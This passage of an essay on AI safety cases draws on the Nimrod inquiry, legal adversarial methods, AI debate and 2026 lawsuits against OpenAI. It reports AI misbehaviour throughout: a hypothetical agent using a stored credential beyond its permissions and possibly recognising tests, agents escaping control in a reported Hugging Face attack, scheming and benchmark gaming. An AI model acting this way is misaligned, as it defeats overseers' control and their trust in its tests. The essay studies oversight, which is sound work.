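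Calling the document a risk report does not prevent omissions either. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an outside commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, argues that the report's 104 pages leave out some catastrophic risks. It proposes a section headed "Risks Not Considered" that gives a reason for each omission. Safety cases could include the same section.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

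On 2 September 2006 RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, refuelled from a tanker over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). Six minutes later the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, killing all 14 people on board. Those on board could not reach the fire, and no automatic system protected that part of the aircraft.

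Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, spent two years investigating for the defence secretary and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot air duct. Design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger.

The Nimrod had a safety case, and its authors had listed this hazard. The work took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Three organisations had a chance to catch the problem:

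- **BAE Systems**, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard, number H73, was in both groups. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.
- **QinetiQ**, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.
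- **The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team** also failed to read the reports carefully. It later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

In November 2004, while this work was still under way, a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". He found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, had reduced the safety case to paperwork. He concluded that if the safety case had been prepared with proper care, it would have identified the fire risks and XV230 would not have been lost. BAE Systems (2009) responded that it had learnt from its mistakes and already made improvements.

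Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of a Nimrod aircraft. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* says the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. This is only partly fair, because Haddon-Cave, who wrote the report, also blamed the design, the aircraft's age, earlier fuel leaks that had alarmed nobody, and years of budget cuts and reorganisation. He called the safety case the best opportunity to find the flaws, which implies that the ministry needed a better one. But he also thought military safety cases had become "positively dangerous", because they reassured people who should have been worried.

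Confirmation bias explains some of what went wrong, especially the belief that 30 years of flying had shown that the aircraft was safe. It does not explain why QinetiQ approved reports it had not read or why BAE Systems concealed unfinished work, and a different form of argument would not have prevented either failure.

M's board could repeat several of these mistakes. It might treat 3,000 clean test runs the way the ministry treated 30 years of flying, and it might call E5 tolerable without asking what the credential could give access to. The board should ask for the list of open doubts at the approval meeting and not vote until someone outside the developer's team has confirmed that they have read the underlying evidence.

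Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them in-house, involve the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and rename them "Risk Cases". None of the operators at the Nimrod's base had helped write the aircraft's original safety case, and very few knew it existed. The equivalent people for M are the engineers who use it every day and may have seen small lapses that nobody recorded.

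Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, still called safety cases "invaluable", but warned that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy because the author sets out to show that the system is safe. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two specialists at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe". M's developer could likewise change its top claim to say that it has found the main ways M could do serious harm and controlled each of them. It would then have to list the harms before arguing that they are controlled, and misuse of credentials would be hard to omit.

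### What controlled studies have found

Accidents alone cannot show whether safety cases help on average, because crash inquiries examine safety cases that failed and miss those that prevented a crash by exposing a fault. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that researchers have not answered this question for most safety activities.

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for errors of reasoning in a small sample of published safety arguments for real systems, including a nuclear waste repository (*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, 2006). They found several kinds, such as leaving out important evidence and generalising from too few cases. They had no comparison group, so their survey doesn't show whether the same engineers would have reasoned better or worse without a structured argument.

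There is better evidence that practice with argument diagrams improves reasoning in general. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) studied first-year university students who took a 12-week seminar in which they diagrammed arguments from philosophy papers. On logical-reasoning questions from the American law school entrance test, they improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group, which means the average seminar student improved more than about three-quarters of that group. But the researchers did not assign students at random, and the seminar also provided individual feedback every week. Students diagramming a philosopher's argument also have no stake in whether it succeeds, unlike a developer writing a safety case.

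In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 256 participants either to teams that built Bayesian networks with special software or to work alone with ordinary office software. The teams did far better on three reasoning problems, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. The networks may account for only part of the difference, because the teams also had training, report templates and one another's help. The researchers also designed the problems to test probabilistic reasoning, which suits Bayesian networks.

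*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a third, less encouraging experiment. Fifty intelligence analysts were randomly assigned to work with or without Heuer's table of evidence and hypotheses, which is supposed to reduce confirmation bias. The evidence that it did was mixed, and there were some signs that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The analysts also skipped some of the steps. M's board could still use such a table to decide what to ask next, but should not trust a conclusion more because it came from one.

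For legal evidence, the closest study is by Leclerc and colleagues, with 15 French magistrates. Two-thirds of the magistrates thought the man accused of the stabbing was guilty, and the rest thought the evidence insufficient. The researchers do not report whether charting changed anyone's verdict, but they observed that judges usually began by listing evidence for each side, and that charting made them examine how the items were connected. In the case of the missing watch, the police had found few text messages on the chambermaid's phone and concluded that she had tried to hide her guilt. The chart showed that this conclusion rested on two guesses: that a 19-year-old would normally have more messages, and that she had deleted them for that reason.

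No published controlled trial seems to have compared reviewers who judge a system with a safety case to reviewers who judge the same system without one. Graydon and Holloway found a similar lack of evidence for methods of calculating confidence. A trial would be feasible for AI agents, because experimenters can plant faults in them and so know the right answer. One group of reviewers could receive a plain file of evidence, a second the same evidence arranged as a safety case, and a third the safety case with an opponent's reply.

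Suppose reviewers found 40% of the faults with the plain file and 60% with a safety case. By the usual sample-size formula, the experimenters would need about 95 reviews of faulty agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need some reviews of sound agents to count false alarms. No single developer would want to pay for hundreds of expert reviews, but several could share the cost.

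### An opponent with a duty to attack

Common-law courts expect each side to present a biased argument and rely on the other side to attack it. Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972), in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, tested whether this helps. They gave some participants information that led them to expect a particular verdict. This expectation affected their judgements less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one person presented it all. The experiment was much simpler than a real trial, but a board that expects M to be safe because earlier agents were safe is in a similar position to those participants.

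The "risk case" suggested by Clymer and colleagues would bring such an opponent into AI safety. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, has cited the idea. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, but the ministry appears to have rejected something different. Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case" was a safety case with a new name and a stronger focus on hazards. The operator would write and maintain it, and nobody was required to argue the other side. The name did not last, and the current British military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still refers to "safety cases" and builds them from claims, arguments and evidence. The manual does describe managing hazards and risks as the overwhelming focus of Haddon-Cave's recommendations, and it stresses that careful thinking matters more than the diagram. The ministry's decision is therefore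 weak evidence against asking a separate team to attack the case for M.

A better objection to appointing an opponent is that people who are only playing the part may do it badly. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone had been told to disagree. This could weaken OpenAI's dissent reports if managers assign them to employees who have no doubts about the training run. The board should choose an opponent who already suspects that M recognises tests, and should let that person pick the line of attack.

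### Do opponents have enough access, skill and independence?

QinetiQ was supposed to be independent and could have read BAE Systems' reports, but it was under no pressure to find fault. If the ministry had required it to submit the strongest argument that the Nimrod was unsafe, it could hardly have done so without opening the reports. It would be useful to require auditors to argue against a safety case, in addition to their usual duty to check it.

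Access to information is a bigger problem for AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first level, which they regard as current best practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second, where auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

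Until then, M's opponent can attack the developer's reasoning but cannot be sure of having seen all the evidence. In a civil lawsuit, a court can order a party to hand over documents that damage its own case. The board could give M's opponent a similar right by refusing to vote until the developer has answered every reasonable request for records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should also be able to interview staff and inspect the model's internals, its training and the company's decision-making records.

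Kelly complained in 2008 that safety cases need someone to build the argument and someone to challenge it, and that the second skill is too often missing. Greenblatt guesses that the best outside groups have more expertise than the likely internal teams at many or most AI companies. He is less sure that outsiders would do much better than employees at companies with stronger safety teams. But he points out that the public can more easily criticise a company for refusing a named outside group than for choosing the wrong employees.

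Pollution control offers a good experiment on auditors' independence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which was run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

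An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund. Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and an AI company. Repeating the measurements would be harder. Unlike a second inspector measuring smoke from a chimney, a second reviewer of M may only offer another opinion. The regulator could instead check opponents by occasionally giving them an agent with a planted fault.

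### Does a contest reward truth or persuasion?

An opponent can correct one bias but introduce another. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), law students investigated a dispute on behalf of clients. Students whose client had the weaker case tended to search harder, so the decision-maker heard facts that were more evenly balanced than the true set. M's board could be misled in the same way if both sides submitted 50 pages and it concluded from this that the question was close. The board should ask each side what it searched for and what it found, including results that did not help its case.

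In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person judges. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, which would let the judge reach the right answer on questions too difficult to settle alone.

Most experiments have used questions about a long story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The results are mixed:

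- Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed judges short written arguments for opposing answers. The arguments did not help them.
- Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.
- Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without any help. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate.
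- Kenton and colleagues (2024) used models as both debaters and judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate always beat a single adviser, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

The result on persuasiveness is encouraging because it suggests that skill in argument helps the honest side more. However, debaters in these experiments could quote passages from the story that helped to settle the question. M's board could similarly use debate to find out what M did with the credential, since the debaters could quote the logs. But no line in the logs is likely to settle whether M recognised the 3,000 tests.

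Barnes and Christiano (2020) also describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong cannot find the faulty step. Safety cases can have hundreds of elements, so a developer could do this unintentionally. The board should not count the opponent's failure to find the faulty step as a point for M. It could require the developer to shorten the argument, or to support the disputed conclusion with evidence that does not depend on the same steps.

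A debate also needs a competent judge, and AI systems are not yet reliable in that role when the subject is AI safety. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models to choose the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

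*TASTE* tested judgements of research proposals, not safety cases, and its models judged without first seeing a debate. Still, the human figure suggests that even an expert would often disagree with the chosen answer, so M's board should not rely on a single judge, human or AI. It could use AI debaters to search M's logs and draft objections, then have several human experts write down their verdicts separately before discussing them.

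## Where a safety decision differs from a trial

The argument for borrowing legal methods for AI safety has three premises:

1. Courts and safety boards both have to decide under uncertainty, from evidence of many kinds.
2. Lawyers' methods for handling such evidence work in trials.
3. Whatever makes those methods work in trials is also present in safety decisions.

AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a good reason only if the researchers also adopt the techniques used in those industries. The same condition applies to anything taken from the courts.

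The first premise is clearly true of M, whose board has to combine test results, an outside review, a company's statement and an incident. The second is less certain. Lawyers almost never used Wigmore's charts, so the courts' track record is not evidence that the charts work. Courts have used cross-examination and standards of proof for much longer, but they seldom learn whether a verdict was right. When DNA tests allowed an independent check, they cleared several hundred people whom American juries had convicted. A safety board can check its methods more easily, by planting faults in copies of M.

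### What the trial supplies

The third premise is the weakest. Goodwin argues that Wigmore could leave some hard problems out of his method because the trial had already solved them.

One difference is where an argument should start. If a victim testifies that the accused attacked him, the jurors may think he is mistaken, but they all heard him say it. Everyone can accept that he gave this testimony and argue only about what follows from it. M's board knows about the 3,000 test runs only from the developer, so even the starting point is open to dispute.

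Outside evaluators with enough access could give a board firmer starting evidence. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced in October. Six METR staff are getting access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, including to hardware, offices and internal tools. METR will publish its assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Neely points out that Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories.

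A trial also has an opposing advocate. Wigmore assumed that advocates persuade a jury by setting out reasoning it can follow. Goodwin finds this plausible in court, partly because of the rules but mainly because the opposing advocate will point out any lapse. The independent reviewer in the process that Buhl and colleagues describe has no duty to point out lapses.

Finally, Wigmore assumed that the fact-finder's reasoning is mostly sound. Goodwin thinks this is reasonable in a trial because judges and jurors are responsible for reaching a correct decision and must be able to defend it. They also have no stake in the result. A judge who owned shares in one of the parties would have to step aside, but the directors of M's developer have a duty to the company that wants to use M.

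A regulator would be more neutral, and a court even more so. According to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026), Anthropic's draft bill would let the US Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Such a hearing would have an opponent, a shared record and a neutral fact-finder, but only for the few models that the government challenged.

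So the third premise is false of most AI safety decisions today, but companies and lawmakers could make it truer without copying an American trial. Goodwin notes that courts in civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, establish facts more by inquiry than by argument. In serious French cases, an investigating judge looks for evidence on both sides, questions witnesses and orders expert reports. M's board could work much like this if it had the power to order new tests and did not depend on the developer for information.

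### Differences that would remain

Even a neutral board with an appointed opponent would face a different kind of question from a court. A trial usually concerns one past event, but the top claim about M covers every task it will do. Suppose M has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm in each task. The board could be almost certain that M will cause no serious harm in the next one. But if M does 100,000 tasks a month, there is about a 10% chance of serious harm in the first month and a 70% chance within a year.

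Courts do make some predictions, for example when they decide whether a psychiatric patient is dangerous. Predictions can also be easier to test than claims about the past. Wigmore doubted that there could be a logic of proof partly because nobody can verify a past event scientifically, whereas engineers can run M again under different conditions. The developer can also make serious harm less likely, for example by removing M's access to stored credentials, while the facts of a 1921 shooting are fixed. A contest over whether M is safe could distract both sides from making such changes.

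**Retraining.** A developer can change M while people are still arguing about its safety, whereas the event at issue in a trial is fixed. If the developer retrained M every six weeks, the three-week outside review would take up half the time that the version it examined was in use. The clean test runs (E1) and the written reasoning (E3) would soon describe a version that nobody was using. The developer might also train M on the evidence itself, such as the record of the credential incident (E5). M may then learn to leave credentials alone in general, or only in situations that resemble that record.

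A Wigmore chart would help the developer keep the safety case up to date as the system changes, because it shows which conclusions depend on each item of evidence. After a small change, the developer could repeat only the tests that the change affects. After retraining, it would have to repeat most of the tests, so a cheap test that it can run every time may be more useful than one expensive review.

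**Finality.** Courts deliberately make verdicts hard to reopen. In most circumstances, prosecutors cannot retry an acquitted person for the same offence, even if they find better evidence. A board that treated its approval of M this way would be reckless. Other court decisions offer a better pattern. A judge who orders a factory to stop polluting, or decides which parent a child will live with, can usually change the order if circumstances change. Similarly, the board would attach conditions and a review date to its approval, and anyone with new evidence could ask it to reconsider. Feakins and colleagues likewise call safety cases dynamic documents, and object to a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn successful arguments into fixed standards.

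**Unproven warrants.** Common sense is a poor guide to agents like M. Courts hear experts on unfamiliar subjects, but this works only if the experts' field has tested its own rules. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Courts had accepted hair and bite-mark comparisons for decades. Defence lawyers could challenge these methods but had little research to cite. An opponent of M's developer would have the same trouble challenging the claim that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.

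Some rules of evidence protect the jury from unreliable information, but others protect people's rights at some cost to the truth. An American court may exclude a murder weapon that police found in an illegal search, and it will usually keep a client's conversations with a lawyer secret even if they are relevant. M's board has no similar reason to ignore reliable evidence of danger. If an engineer leaked a log that showed a second credential incident, the board should read the log, whatever it decided to do about the leak.

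Some rules of this kind do suit a safety decision, though. Under the US federal rules, a claimant cannot use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that it was negligent, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. For a similar reason, aviation authorities protect pilots who report their own mistakes. M's developer would hear about fewer lapses if it punished the engineers who reported them.

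### Cotra's alternative: investigate first

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, says it is too early to discuss verifying companies' claims about the risk that humanity loses control of AI. She considers the claims too vague to verify or disprove, and says that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. Even a forecast for the next few months is very uncertain, because AI might suddenly start to improve itself much faster.

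Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence. Investigators would form precise, testable hypotheses about the risk and look for many different ways to test them, instead of trying to prove or disprove the claims in a safety case. They would then publish as much of the evidence as possible so that readers could form their own views.

She expects three benefits from publication. First, companies could copy each other's methods. They find it hard, socially and legally, to share details with competitors in private, so they rely mainly on public documents, which seldom contain enough detail for this. Second, outside scientists could help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain less than company employees do from moving fast. Third, other scientists could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company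 to get away with choosing a friendly one.

In M's case, an investigator might start from the hypothesis that M takes credentials when the permitted way of finishing a task fails. The investigator could give M 400 tasks and make the login stop working halfway through 200 of them. Suppose M tried another credential in 12 of the blocked tasks and in none of the others. This would show the board that M is much more likely to break the rules when it is stuck, and that the 3,000 clean runs mean little unless many of them included obstacles. Other companies could repeat the experiment on their own agents. Someone writing a safety case for the developer might never have thought of this experiment, because they would have been looking for evidence that M behaves well.

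Cotra acknowledges that evaluators have limited time and must remove some company secrets from what they publish. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not release its prompts or code. The larger difficulty is that a board often has to decide before the research is finished. If it lets engineers use M, it has concluded that the evidence is good enough, and that conclusion depends on an argument even if nobody writes it down. Published evidence does not determine which side loses if the answer remains unclear. Greenblatt's proposal in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* has the same difficulty.

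Cotra still considers evaluating safety cases a valuable role for outsiders. She objects mainly to the order in which people are doing things, and she seems right about that, because better arguments about E1 will not show whether tests predict behaviour in use. A developer that cannot wait for the research should confine M to work where a mistake would do little damage.

### The engineers' alternative: start with the hazards

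Feakins and colleagues also think AI developers have started in the wrong place, but they would start with the design of the system. They use the standard definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

Engineers begin by describing the system and its setting and listing the hazards. They eliminate the hazards they can and make the others less likely or less severe. Some residual risk always remains, and a named risk owner has to accept it or provide more resources to reduce it. The safety case explains and justifies these decisions throughout the system's life. For M, the work might look like this:

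| Step | Decision about M |
|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | Some machines that M uses hold stored credentials |
| Identify the hazardous event | M uses one to enter a system outside its permissions |
| Eliminate the hazard | Remove the credentials wherever possible |
| Reduce the likelihood | Train M to ask before it uses a new credential |
| Reduce the severity | Make the remaining credentials expire after an hour and open only one system |
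| Deal with the residual risk | A named manager accepts it in writing or pays for more work |

The developer might have prevented E5 by doing this before it gave M any work. A trial normally begins only after someone has suffered harm, so lawyers' methods offer little help in designing a safer system. Feakins and colleagues also argue that the organisation around a system may matter more as the system becomes more capable. They criticise earlier work that seemed to treat arguments about a developer's culture as useful only for weaker models.

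Their example covers two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others. The other is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, they base their safety argument on controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For example, a developer cannot remove all the dangerous information from a model's training data because there is too much data. But it can train the model on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, and then add "deliberative alignment", which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner might tolerate the fact that human feedback also makes the model more likely to flatter its users.

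This approach works best for hazards that engineers can recognise in advance, such as stored credentials. Feakins and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which hazardous events a frontier model's developer should list, and that the industry lacks the standards other engineers use to derive safety requirements. They also cite OpenAI and Apollo Research's finding that deliberative alignment cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those rates come from tests, so some of the improvement could have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

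The definition of harm is also a problem. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when it causes harm on that scale, and who decides. M's developer should not wait for a large loss before listing credential misuse as a hazard. But it can list only the hazards it knows about, and experiments like Cotra's could help it find more. If M breaks the rules mainly when a login fails, engineers can add failed logins to the list and design for them.

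### Will lawsuits make developers more careful or more guarded?

Courts may soon examine some companies' safety statements directly. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

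Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. California has not yet proved its allegations. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces.

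A trial would have much that M's board lacks, including an opponent who can demand documents and a judge with no stake in the result. But much of the trial would concern past conduct. A finding that OpenAI had not broken California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, would not show that the company's next model was safe. The public-nuisance claim is closer to a safety decision, because California also wants the court to make OpenAI remove a continuing danger.

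The possible penalties vary widely depending on how the court counts violations. Xinhua reports that California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total would be $5 billion.

Florida also sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). Eight more states filed coordinated suits in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Neely observes that these suits concern what OpenAI said about safety rather than the danger of the model itself. He concludes that either an evaluator or a court will eventually test a company's safety claims, and that an evaluator is cheaper and lets the company choose the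 timing.

Lawyers also see liability as a reason for care. A commentator quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026) expects companies to be in a better position in court if they can show thorough, documented and repeated safety testing. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and blame poor safeguards. M's developer would be much easier to defend if dated records showed that it had investigated E5 and then removed the stored credentials.

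The same records could also hurt the developer. Before an American trial, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. The National Law Review expects claimants to ask for internal safety evaluations and for records of attempts to make models misbehave. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) write in *Product Liability and Safety* that discovery can bring out early drafts of a company's safety language. A claimant's lawyer could show a jury the table of doubts about M, point to the open entry on test recognition and argue that the developer knew about that doubt. A developer that feared this might not let anyone write the table.

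Frank public statements carry a similar risk. In November, four nonprofits sued five AI companies, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings against them. These include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

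Precise statements may carry more legal risk than vague ones. In one lawsuit over a company's statements about AI, challenges to the technical statements survived an early ruling, while challenges to the plain-English versions failed (Law360, 2026). In a suit against the software company GitLab, the words "we believe" helped the defence. A cautious lawyer might therefore replace "M exceeds its permissions in fewer than one task in 1,000" with "we believe M is safe". The phrase "we believe" resembles one of Toulmin's qualifiers but doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is.

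General Motors took guarded writing so far that a company presentation told staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. American regulators published the presentation in 2014, after the company had taken about a decade to recall cars with a dangerous ignition switch. The presentation did not cause the delay by itself, but avoiding such words makes it harder for engineers to warn their managers about defects.

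Whether lawsuits encourage care depends largely on whether companies are free to stay silent. California's case rests partly on a gap between what OpenAI said and what it did. A company can close such a gap by improving its practices or by saying less, and saying less is usually cheaper. If the law required developers to publish a safety case and report every serious incident, they could not avoid liability by saying nothing, and they would have more reason to make sure their statements were true.

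Lawmakers could also protect frank internal criticism. A 2005 US law keeps certain analyses of medical errors out of lawsuits but leaves patients' ordinary records available. A similar rule for AI could protect a reviewer's written doubts about M, but not the test results, the logs or the facts of E5. The rule would have to be narrow, because a broad privilege would give companies another reason to withhold evidence. California already complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.
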